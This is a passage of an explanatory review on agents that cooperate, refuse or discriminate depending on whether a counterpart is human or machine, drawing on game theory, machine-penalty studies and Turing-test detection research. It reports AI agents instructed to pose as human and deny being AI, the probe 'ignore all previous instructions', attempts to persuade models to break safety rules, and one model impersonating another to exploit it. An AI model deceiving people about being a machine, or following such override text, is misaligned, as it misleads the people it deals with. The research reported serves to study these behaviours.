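# Agents that cooperate or refuse depending on whether the counterpart is human or machine

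## What it means to condition cooperation on the counterpart's type

Some agents, human and artificial, cooperate with a counterpart or refuse to, depending on whether they believe it is a human or a machine. Suppose a shopping agent, a program that buys things for a customer, is looking for a second-hand camera. A person and a program that sells for a shop both list the same model in the same condition, at the same price and with the same right of return. The agent buys from the person at once, but demands a discount from the program or skips its listing altogether. Since the offers are the same, the agent is acting on the counterpart's *type*, meaning whether it is a human or a machine. Choosing how to act based on the counterpart's believed type is *type-conditioning*.

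AI agents already trade with each other, and some human-run businesses on the open web already refuse to deal with them. In *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace that the AI company Anthropic ran for employees at its San Francisco office, Anthropic's Claude models did all the buying and selling of the employees' belongings and closed 186 deals. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) reports that on 20 September 2026, customers who sent Meta's shopping agent Muse to Amazon got a page that turned the agent away.

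### Three games that measure cooperation

In a social dilemma each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, and yet both end up worse off if both act that way. The donation game is about the simplest case. Each of two players decides whether to pay a cost *c* so that the other receives a benefit *b*, where *b* is greater than *c*. Paying is cooperation and keeping the money is defection. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the payoffs are:

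| Your choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 2, the other gets 2 | You get −1, the other gets 3 |
| You defect | You get 3, the other gets −1 | You get 0, the other gets 0 |

Defecting always earns you 1 more than cooperating, because you save the cost of cooperating. But if both players defect, each gets nothing, when they could have had 2 each. In general, the four payoffs are *b* − *c*, −*c*, *b* and 0, where *b* is the benefit a player receives when the other cooperates and *c* is the cost of cooperating. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) treats this game as a simplified prisoner's dilemma. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) shows that the average payoff in a population equals (*b* − *c*) times the share of choices that are cooperative. If a belief about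 machines lowers cooperation from 80% of choices to 60%, the average payoff falls from 1.6 to 1.2.

In the version of the trust game used in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), a sender has $10 and passes any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver then returns as much or as little as they like. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) explains that the amount sent measures trust and the amount returned measures reciprocity. Textbook theory predicts that if both players are purely selfish, the sender passes nothing.

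The public goods game can be played in groups, but *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) uses a two-player version. Each player gets 10 points a round and puts any number of them into a pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and split equally. Each point contributed returns only 0.8 to the player who contributed it, so if one player puts in 8 points and the other puts in 2, the first finishes the round with 10 points and the second with 16.

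### What an agent can condition on

An agent never observes its counterpart's type directly. It has a *label*, which is whatever it has been told about that type, and experimenters can make the label true or false. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a human or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. People cooperated more with the bots than with human partners, but disclosing that the bots were bots removed this advantage. Psychologists and economists use the term "machine penalty" for the general pattern in which people cooperate less with a partner because they believe it is a machine.

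An agent can also condition its cooperation on the counterpart's conduct rather than its type. The strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates on the first move and then copies the counterpart's previous move. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) recounts that tit-for-tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, won a tournament Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. A tit-for-tat player doesn't need to know whether its counterpart is human or machine, but if the machines it meets defect more than the humans do, it will defect more against machines. A difference in how an agent treats humans and machines therefore does not by itself show that the agent conditions on type.

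Conduct covers what the counterpart has done to the agent itself, and an individual *record* adds what it has done to others. The conditional cooperators in *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (2016) help recipients with a good reputation, withhold help from those with a bad one, and may have to pay for the information. When an agent must pay to look up a record but can see a type label for free, type becomes a tempting shortcut, even if the agent cares only about how the counterpart will behave.

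Machines can also condition on whether the counterpart is a copy of themselves, which has no close human equivalent. This is a narrower category than "machine", since most machines an agent meets are not copies of it. An exact copy in the same position will probably make the same choice, so in the donation game both players will probably get 2 or both get 0, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Long and Teplica tried to isolate the effect of facing oneself with prompts that described the opponent either as another AI agent or as the very model that was playing, though it was never actually a copy. The opponent is a machine in both descriptions, so any difference in play comes from the idea of facing oneself. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and both had instructions to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less on average when told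 it was playing itself. When both had instructions to be selfish, it contributed about 3 points more. The effect is fragile, though. After the experimenters reworded the prompts and stopped asking for reasoning, no average gap for any of their four models exceeded 1.3 points.

### Four ways to respond

Whatever the basis for the distinction, an agent can act on it in several ways. It can *defect*, which means entering the interaction and taking the selfish option. It can cooperate on worse terms, as the camera buyer does when it asks only the machine for a discount. It can *refuse* the interaction, which leaves both sides with what they would have had without it. Or it can cooperate more closely than usual.

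*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured the hostile responses separately. In it, 2,905 people played five short games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for the other player. People defected more often against ChatGPT in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation fell from 56% with a human decision-maker to 49%. They also offered worse terms in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The average offer fell from 4.81 to 4.53. In a trust game, the share of people who trusted the other side fell from 74% to 62%, which is closer to refusal because a sender who passes nothing leaves both players where they started.

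Refusal and defection are easy to run together, and the donation game shows how they differ. Let the *outside option*, what each side gets if they do not interact, be 0. Against a counterpart that cooperates, defecting earns you 3 and costs the counterpart 1. Refusing earns you nothing and costs the counterpart only the gain of 2 that it might have had. Against a counterpart that defects, refusing and defecting both end at 0 for each side, and nobody could tell them apart from the payoffs. (Whether refusal pays depends on how the outside option compares with what the agent expects from dealing.)

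In some models, defecting cannot be told apart from refusing to interact. In the one-sided donation game of *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012), one player chooses whether to give and the other only receives, so a donor who gives nothing leaves both at 0, as if they had never met. In the public goods game, by contrast, defecting means staying in the group and taking a share of the pool without contributing, while refusing means leaving the group.

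*Selective interaction*, dealing with some available counterparts and refusing others, can also be a step toward defection. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites experiments by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. Dishonest participants preferred the machine, avoiding humans in order to treat a machine worse.

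Even when a deal fails because the counterpart is a machine, nobody may have refused it, since refusal here requires a decision not to deal. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that human-verification checks at Walmart held up the assistant Muse, even though Walmart is one of Muse's retail partners and says it never meant the checks to stop it. The customer sees the same failure as at Amazon.

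Researchers have studied closer cooperation less than hostile responses. The camera buyer might reveal the customer's top price to a machine seller that reveals its own lowest price in return, and the two could settle at once, whereas a human seller would haggle. Machine sellers can also cooperate at the buyer's expense by keeping their prices high together.

### Who discriminates against whom

An agent discriminates when it treats one type of counterpart worse than it would treat the other in the same position. The agent and its counterpart can each be human or machine, and research has covered the four possible pairings very unevenly.

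| Who discriminates | Against humans | Against machines |
|---|---|---|
| A human | Some evidence, mostly about people who prefer a machine partner for their own ends | Much evidence, from well over a hundred experiments |
| A machine | Little evidence, with mixed results | Little evidence, mostly from simulations |

Nearly all the solid evidence concerns people who face machines. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, reviewed 162 studies comparing the two kinds of partner and pooled the results of 146. People behaved less generously towards machines, for instance sharing less money, but the pooled studies showed no clear difference in people's willingness to rely on a partner under risk, so the fall in trust that Dvorak and colleagues measured is not a general rule. The pooled studies also stop at 2024,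 before shopping agents were common. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, another experiment, found the machine penalty among nearly 2,000 people in a repeated public goods game.

Few studies have tested whether machines treat humans and other machines differently. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, divided 64 agents built on large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) into two arbitrary groups and had them split points between pairs of recipients. The agents favoured members of their own group, but the favouritism disappeared when the other group was described as human, so on this task they treated machines in the other group worse than humans in it. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked eight language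 models to choose between a human expert and an algorithm for a task and found that their biases changed with how the choice was presented. Markets made up only of AI agents, such as the simulated one in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), cannot show whether agents treat humans differently, because they contain no human counterpart for comparison.

### Hard cases

*A truly human interface* (2015) calls a person who reads out an AI's answers an echoborg. In one of its experiments, 20 people each talked face to face for ten minutes with someone who spoke only a chatbot's lines, and 17 of them never suspected that a machine was involved. Most of the people who typed to the same chatbots through a text window did suspect it. These were the crude chatbots of a decade ago, so people were convinced almost entirely by the speaker's human body.

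For questions of cooperation, a counterpart's type is best defined by who chooses the action. A person who must repeat a machine's lines counts as a machine, while one who may edit or overrule them counts as a human with an adviser. Many real cases fall in between, and people seem to respond to them by degree. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, Niszczota and Grützner (2026) let 491 people spend their own money to destroy the bonuses of others who had counted emojis in five grids, with or without a language model's help. Participants destroyed an average of 36% of the bonus of those who had relied on the model for all five grids, and they destroyed more as use of the model increased. The researchers attribute this to resentment of unearned reward. On that reading, participants were punishing what the users did, so the result is more about conduct than type.

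A *delegate*, a machine that acts for a person who gains or loses by what it does, counts as a machine by the same test, but people take some account of the fact that the money at stake is still a human's. Von Schenk and colleagues varied who received the machine's earnings. About 30% of participants shared with a fellow human, and about 24% shared with a machine whose earnings went to a person. The figure fell to 13% when the machine kept its earnings and to 9% when nobody received them. Replacing the human with a machine therefore lowered sharing by about 6 points, and removing the human beneficiary lowered it by another 11 to 15. The team also examined 160 earlier studies and found that 132 had not told participants where the machine's money went. In the team's own experiment, participants who weren't told shared about as rarely as those who knew that the machine kept it. Much of the evidence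 on the machine penalty may therefore combine reluctance to deal with a machine and indifference to a payoff that no human receives.

Courts and shops also have to decide whether to treat a person's AI agent as the person or as a machine. In August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, a US federal appeals court ruled that the shopper, not the agent's vendor, accesses the website, as Search Engine Journal reports. On that view, a shop that refuses the agent refuses its own customer. The auction site eBay distinguishes by who makes the decision. Its user agreement bars agents that place orders without human review but allows some searching and browsing by AI, according to The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* (2026). Whether eBay accepts a program can therefore depend on what the program is doing.

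Suppose the camera buyer avoids machine sellers only because several of them took its money and sent nothing. It conditions on type if it now avoids every machine, including one with a spotless history, however good its reasons. If it avoids only the sellers that cheated it, it is responding to their conduct. A researcher can test for conditioning on type by keeping the offer, conduct and record fixed, changing only whether the seller is labelled human or machine, and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

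An agent's reason for treating humans and machines differently still affects what would change its behaviour. An agent that uses type as a stand-in for missing information, which economists call statistical discrimination, should stop doing so once it can easily check a seller's record, but an agent that simply disfavours machines will not. An agent that refuses every machine because it was cheated gathers no new experience of them, so it cannot notice if machine sellers have become honest.

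## How agents tell humans from machines, and how often they are wrong

An agent that treats machines differently must first identify which of its counterparts are machines. It may have a reliable label, or it may be able to ask the counterpart or demand a credential that only a human could hold. Otherwise it has to infer from behaviour whether the counterpart is human. Most experiments on this kind of inference use text chat, where a judge has only the counterpart's words and timing. Mistakes in either direction matter. A camera buyer that mistakes a human seller for a program demands a discount it would not have asked of a person, and someone who mistakes a generous bot for a human may credit humans with its generosity.

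### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

A judge can mistake a machine for a human or a human for a machine, so one accuracy figure doesn't describe it well. The *hit rate* is the share of machines that the judge calls machines. The *false alarm rate* is the share of humans that it calls machines. A judge that calls everybody a machine has a hit rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%, so its verdicts carry no information.

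Psychologists measure how well a judge separates the two types with a quantity called *d*′ ("d-prime"). The standard model behind it assumes that each counterpart leaves the judge with an impression of how machine-like it is. Impressions of humans scatter around one average in a bell curve, and impressions of machines scatter around a higher average with the same spread. The judge says "machine" whenever the impression passes some threshold. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is *d*′, which researchers calculate as

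*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

where *z*(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area below it. A judge with a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 50% has a *d*′ of about 1, and so does one with rates of 69% and 31%. The second judge is just as perceptive but has a higher threshold, so it flags fewer machines and fewer humans. A *d*′ of 0 means that the judge flags humans as often as machines.

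### People with no reason for suspicion

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into groups of three for a ten-minute text discussion of a survival exercise, a film plot or a moral dilemma about self-driving cars. In many groups, one or two members were AI agents. The researchers did not tell participants that a teammate might be a machine, and they instructed the agents to write casually, make occasional slips and keep pretending to be human if anyone asked.

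Afterwards each participant judged each teammate to be human, AI or "not sure", giving 685 judgments about machines and 887 about humans. Participants judged machines to be AI 31.7% of the time (the hit rate) and humans to be AI 27.6% of the time (the false alarm rate). The resulting sensitivity, *d*′, was 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257, which includes zero. A judge with that sensitivity, and a threshold midway between the averages for humans and machines, would be right about 52% of the time. About one judgment in six was "not sure", and excluding those raises the two rates only to 38% and 33%. Participants who knew more about AI did no better.

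The conversations did contain usable cues. In groups of two humans and one agent, a statistical model that used word choice and timing identified the agent 95.3% of the time, compared with a third by guessing. It did just as well without the timing. The agents used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. People misread one of the strongest cues. They were less suspicious of teammates who wrote more conversationally, although the agents wrote more conversationally than the humans did. But the statistical model had learned from labelled conversations with agents running on the same kinds of prompts, and an agent that meets an unfamiliar machine has no such training set.

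Participants' trust depended more on how a counterpart behaved than on whether it was human or machine. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in humans at 5.47 on average and in machines at 5.22. Among the machines, average trust was 5.57 for agents told to be supportive and 4.87 for agents told to disagree.

### What suspicion and shared knowledge add

People do not do much better once they know that a machine is present. In the 1,023 games of *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator chatted with a human and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 36% of games when it was instructed only to seem human, and in 73% when it was also instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.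 According to UC San Diego's own account of the work, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, models also passed in 15-minute conversations.

Some of the errors came from the questions interrogators asked. They made small talk in 61% of games, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few people did this, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the tactics worked or whether better interrogators happened to choose them.

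Shared knowledge seems to be a better basis for telling humans from machines. Undergraduates mistook GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human in 69% of games, compared with 76% for paid participants recruited online, and researchers at UC San Diego suggest that the students could draw on campus life to test one another. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle schoolers sat in one room and chatted by text with each other and with an equal number of bots, each of which imitated one of them. They then voted on who was a machine. On the first day 79.3% of their votes were correct, and on the second 86.7%, even though the researchers had by then given the bots more personal details. The gain is statistically weak, but the students' tactics clearly changed. The share of messages that drew on things a bot could not know, such as the colour of the wall, rose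 from 3% to 15%.

The students also mistook some humans for bots, voting out classmates whose spelling and grammar were too good. Their accuracy is probably about as high as can be expected, because the bots ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, and each student could immediately recognise the bot claiming to be them. Strangers who trade online don't share a classroom, so they lack the second advantage.

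### Machines as judges

Software can do better than people at telling humans from machines in the same conversations. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) took 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games and asked a range of programs to pick the conversation in each pair where the party being questioned was human. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, was right for 89.41% of pairs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for 77.92% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 75.94%. The human interrogators, who held the conversations live, were right for 54.58% of the same pairs. Some language models did worse than chance, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that scored below 50%, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mistook the machine for the human about 60% of the time.

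The two best language models owed their overall scores to witnesses that had no persona:

| Judge | All pairs | AI witness without a persona | AI witness with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The persona was a short set of instructions to be 19, chill and a bit nerdy, keep most replies under five words, and never end a sentence with a full stop. It brought the accuracy of two strong models close to chance but had little effect on GPTZero, which relies on how predictable each successive word is to a language model. However, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 59% when the witness was ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 caught ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models more than it detects machines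 in general.

All these scores probably overstate how accurate the judges would be in ordinary dealings, for two reasons. The language models used as witnesses were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all older than the best judges, whose training data may have included their output. The interrogators also knew that one witness was a machine and asked questions meant to expose it, so the transcripts hold more evidence than a chat about a second-hand camera would. On the other hand, every language model in the data had instructions to pass as human, so a sales program without such instructions should be easier to spot.

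Smaller models tend to err by calling machines human. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people and a set of small open models chatted in groups of four for three minutes, then every member, human or machine, said who was human. People were right 72% of the time and the models 47%, largely because the models called too many participants human. Schumacher and colleagues gave the students' transcripts to three language models and scored them on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.68, while calling every player human scored 0.65.

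### From pairs to single counterparts

Most agents in a market meet one counterpart at a time. Judging whether a single counterpart is human or machine is harder than picking the machine out of a pair, because a judge who sees both can compare them and knows that exactly one is a machine.

The bell-curve model gives an estimate of how much harder the single case is. In a pair, the judge names whichever witness seems more machine-like. The difference between the two impressions has an average of *d*′ and a standard deviation of √2, so the judge is right with probability Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ reverses *z* and gives the share of the bell curve below a point. An accuracy of 78% on pairs, about what Opus 4.6 achieved, therefore implies

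*d*′ = √2 × *z*(0.78) ≈ 1.41 × 0.77 ≈ 1.09

When the judge sees one counterpart and sets its threshold midway between the two averages, it is right with probability Φ(*d*′/2) = Φ(0.55), or about 71%. Its hit rate is 71% and its false alarm rate is 29%. Hager and colleagues also ran GPTZero on single conversations, so its results can be used to check this formula. GPTZero's 89.41% accuracy on pairs implies about 81% on single conversations, but it scored 77.38%, so the formula slightly overestimated its accuracy.

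Now suppose that the agent meets 1,000 counterparts and that 20% of them are machines:

| | Judged a machine | Judged a human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 142 | 58 | 200 |
| Humans | 232 | 568 | 800 |
| Total | 374 | 626 | 1,000 |

Of the 374 counterparts that the agent flags as machines, 232 (62%) are human. The agent flags 29% of humans and 71% of machines, but because humans outnumber machines four to one, it flags more humans than machines. If half of all counterparts were machines, 71% of its flags would be correct. The agent would do much worse against machines with a persona. Opus 4.6 scored 59% on pairs with such machines, which implies about 56% accuracy on single cases. At that accuracy, with machines again making up 20% of counterparts, roughly three in four flagged counterparts would be human.

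A judge that ignores how common each type is can be wrong more often than one that always guesses the more common type. The judge in the table is right 71% of the time, but calling everyone human would be right 80% of the time. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), experts read transcripts of therapy sessions and said whether the therapist was an AI. They were right 56% of the time, but answering "AI" every time would have scored 67%, because language models had played the therapist in two thirds of the transcripts.

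An agent that knows machines are rare can demand stronger evidence before it flags a counterpart as a machine. In this example, the most accurate threshold flags 47 machines and 28 humans, so most flagged counterparts are machines. But it misses 153 of the 200 machines, and its overall accuracy is 82%, barely above what the agent would get by calling everyone human.

Whether an agent gains by refusing flagged counterparts depends on how much it loses from each kind of mistake. Suppose it plays the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, and that every human cooperates and every machine defects, which is the assumption most favourable to refusal. The agent cooperates with everyone it accepts, so it gains 2 from each human and loses 1 to each machine. If it accepts all 1,000, it ends with 1,600 − 200 = 1,400. If it refuses the 374 it flagged under the midway threshold, it keeps 568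 humans and 58 machines and ends with 1,136 − 58 = 1,078. Under the stricter threshold it ends with 1,391, still slightly less than if it refused nobody. In both cases, it loses more by turning away humans than it saves by avoiding machines. Under the midway threshold, refusal would leave the agent better off only if it lost more than about 3.3 to each defecting machine.

### Recognising which machine it is

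Some agents may need to know more than whether the counterpart is a machine. For example, an agent that cooperates with copies of itself has to recognise them. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed language models the answers that other models had given to prompts such as maths problems, coding tasks and political questions, and asked them to pick the author's model family from a list. Many models recognised text from their own family more than 90% of the time. But their F1 scores were much lower (0.37 for OpenAI's models on maths), which suggests that they also claimed much of the text from other families as their own. Accuracy averaged 33.8% when the author model was released before the judging model's training data ended, and 14.9% when it was released later. Existing models therefore have difficulty identifying a newly released model unless they can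 look it up.

Choi and colleagues then told models which model they were dealing with. Models explaining maths problems to a weaker partner adapted their explanations, and the partner's accuracy rose by up to 10%, while strong partners gained almost nothing. When models knew which model would grade their answers, the grader mostly preferred those answers to the ones they had written without knowing. Knowing another model's identity did not reliably help a model persuade it to break its safety rules. The researchers supplied the identity in all three experiments, so the results don't show whether models would act on their own guesses. The identity was always that of a machine, so the experiments did not test how models would treat a human.

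Newer models are better at recognising copies of themselves in conversation, although the ability varies widely. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026), each of nine models questioned a partner that was either another copy of itself or a different model told to imitate it. Guessing would be right half the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 77% and GPT-5.4 only 55%. Longer conversations helped the strong judges. When Gemini was imitating Opus, Opus's success rate rose from 40% after one turn to 90% after three or more. But if Gemini had asked a real copy of Opus just one question beforehand, Opus could no longer tell the two apart. A different model could therefore exploit an agent that cooperates with apparent copies of itself, if it has studied that agent first.

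## How people treat machine counterparts

The machine penalty is the drop in cooperation, trust or generosity caused by believing that a counterpart is a machine. It excludes any drop caused by the machine's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues pooled studies in which the machine performed as well as the human it replaced. They estimated the penalty separately for each kind of response, because combining them would hide differences. Their measure, Hedges' *g*, is people's average response to machines minus their average response to humans, in standard deviations, so a negative value means a penalty.

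| Response | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Trusting behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

If generosity follows a bell curve, a *g* of −0.65 means that the average person facing a machine is less generous than about 74% of people facing a human. The equivalent figure for strategic choices is 53%, and it would be 50% if people treated machines and humans the same.

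Some of the sharing took place in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. A selfish player keeps everything, so people who share care about the other player or want to act decently. In many strategic games, even a selfish player has a reason to cooperate, because the partner may reciprocate. The contrast between the two estimates therefore suggests that people care less about what happens to a machine, although the estimates come from different sets of studies.

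The small estimate for strategic choices is still consistent with people cooperating less with machines in the prisoner's dilemma. When about half of people cooperate, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the estimate is a drop of about 4 points, with an interval from a 9-point drop to a very slight rise. The drop in cooperation from 56% to 49% with ChatGPT is within that interval.

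### Distrust and exploitation

People might cooperate less with a machine out of *distrust*, because they expect it to defect and want to protect themselves. Or they might defect even though they expect it to cooperate, which is *exploitation*.

Cooperation rates alone cannot separate the two. Suppose that 80% of people expect a human partner to cooperate, that 80% of those people cooperate in return, and that nobody cooperates with a partner they expect to defect. The cooperation rate is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Now replace the human with a machine:

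| | Expect cooperation | Return it when they expect it | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Machine, with distrust | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Machine, with exploitation | 80% | 60% | 48% |

An experimenter who records each person's expectation as well as their choice can tell which share has fallen. The choice of game can also help. In the stag hunt, two players do best if both cooperate, so nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. If people cooperate less with machines in this game, they probably doubt that the machine will cooperate.

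The best-known evidence that people exploit AI agents predates ChatGPT. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Deroy and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played four classic games, and a new one about reciprocity, with either a human or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but they cooperated with it less. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) add that people in those experiments felt less guilty about exploiting an AI. Yasseri and colleagues describe this as an unequal obligation, in which people count on the machine's cooperation but feel less bound to return it.

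Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, also asked participants in a prisoner's dilemma what they expected their partner to do. Those who expected cooperation were more likely to defect if their partner was an artificial agent, even though the agent played on behalf of a human who would be worse off as a result.

The two sets of experiments differ on when people exploit machines. Anwar and Georgalos, drawing on the work of Karpus and colleagues, describe the penalty against machines as clearest in one-shot games. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found no difference in how people treated humans and artificial agents in one-shot games, and found a penalty only when the game was repeated a fixed number of times. One possible reason is that a repeated game lets people watch a partner cooperate before they take advantage of it, but that would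 not explain why participants in the earlier experiments exploited machines at the first opportunity.

### Games with nothing to exploit

Exploitation can't explain everything, because people also do worse with machines in games where they have nothing to gain from defecting. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the ChatGPT experiment with 2,905 people, reports results for all five games. One was a pure coordination game, in which both players gain if they pick the same option and neither gains from a mismatch, so choosing a different option exploits nobody. The most popular option was "earth", which 64% of people chose when matching with a human but only 57% chose when matching with ChatGPT. Participants seem to have been less sure what ChatGPT would pick, and those who found its decisions hard to predict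 showed a larger drop across the games as a whole.

The researchers combined the choices from the five games into an index of how much people's decisions served the players' joint welfare. The index averaged 0.69 for decisions aimed at a human and 0.65 for decisions aimed at ChatGPT. They estimated that this difference would cost players 6% of their expected earnings, ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game.

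ChatGPT always played on behalf of a human participant, who received whatever it won, so the lack of a human beneficiary cannot explain the penalty here. Tailoring ChatGPT's decisions to that participant's answers to seven personality questions did not reduce the penalty. However, each participant made two decisions side by side, one for playing with a human and one for playing with ChatGPT. This may have prompted some participants to treat the two differently when they would not have done so if they had faced ChatGPT alone.

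In another condition, the partner could hand the decision to ChatGPT without the participant finding out. Partners did so 42% of the time, and participants expected many of them to. If people had weighed up the two possibilities, their decisions should have fallen between those for a known human and those for a known machine. Participants who knew that their partner had chosen to delegate scored 0.63 on the welfare index, against 0.71 when they knew that the partner had decided in person. Weighting these by how often partners delegated gives

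0.58 × 0.71 + 0.42 × 0.63 ≈ 0.68

The actual score was 0.71, the same as for a known human. So people treated a partner that might be a machine as they would a human. Similarly, in the 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, bots kept their advantage when their identity was hidden.

In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) studied participants who could not use AI themselves, and varied whether the other members of their group could consult it. Merely knowing that the others might do so made participants contribute less in a public goods game and put less effort into a weakest-link game, where the group's result depends on whoever contributes least and any effort above that minimum is wasted.

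In the weakest-link game, players again can't gain by exploiting others, since a player who contributes too little lowers everyone's payoff, including their own. Participants also expected smaller contributions from people who might use AI, and thought smaller contributions were appropriate. The share of people who matched what others gave hardly changed. This is close to the distrust row in the table above, since people were still willing to return cooperation but expected less of it.

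It is unclear why the mere possibility of AI use was harmless in one experiment and harmful in the other. Participants in both faced others who could use AI when they could not, so unequal access does not explain the difference. But in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment the AI made the decision itself, whereas Atella-Suri and Kube's group members could ask it for advice and then decide for themselves. Atella-Suri and Kube also compared their participants with people in groups without AI, while Dvorak and colleagues' benchmark came from people who were making decisions about both humans and ChatGPT.

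### Fair machines and generous machines

If exploitation drives much of the penalty, making a machine more generous may not help it. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested this with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities. Each played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in every round. Before choosing, the two players each sent two messages. The partners were either other students or agents built on GPT-4, which had one of three personas:

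- The *cooperative* agent tried to maximise the two players' joint earnings, and it cooperated almost every time.
- The *selfish* agent cared only about its own earnings and mostly defected.
- The *fair* agent balanced its own interest against the joint interest, with slightly more weight on its own. It usually cooperated but sometimes broke a promise to do so.

Half of the students knew whether their partners were humans or machines. Among them, those who faced fair agents cooperated about as often as those who faced humans, with a statistically insignificant gap of 0.11 standard deviations. Compared with cooperation with humans, cooperation was about half a standard deviation lower with cooperative agents and nearly a full standard deviation lower with selfish ones.

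The students' reaction to selfish agents needs no special explanation, since people would also defect against a selfish human. Their treatment of cooperative agents is harder to explain by distrust, because they rated these agents as more trustworthy, fair and cooperative than human partners but still broke more of their promises to the agents.

But the other half of the students were told only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", and the main results were the same for them. Unless these students guessed that they were dealing with machines, at least part of the gap was a response to their partners' behavior. A student who meets a series of partners who always cooperate learns that defecting is safe, whether the partners are humans or machines. To show that people exploit generous machines more than equally generous humans, the experiment would have needed human partners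 who always cooperated too.

Wang and colleagues attribute the fair agents' success to a kind of reciprocity that people recognise from each other, where someone is willing to cooperate but stops when others don't. Across all three personas, students cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises. But the personas also differed in what they wrote and how they reasoned, and the researchers describe these links as correlations. The findings therefore don't show that adding a few broken promises to a cooperative agent would make people treat it better.

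The fair agents may not have entirely escaped the penalty either. Students made agreements to cooperate more often with fair agents than with other students, but they also broke more of them. They rated the fair agents far more cooperative than human partners and more than a standard deviation more trustworthy, yet cooperated with them no more often. If a machine has to behave better than a human to get the same treatment, people are still penalizing it for being a machine.

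### Talking to the machine

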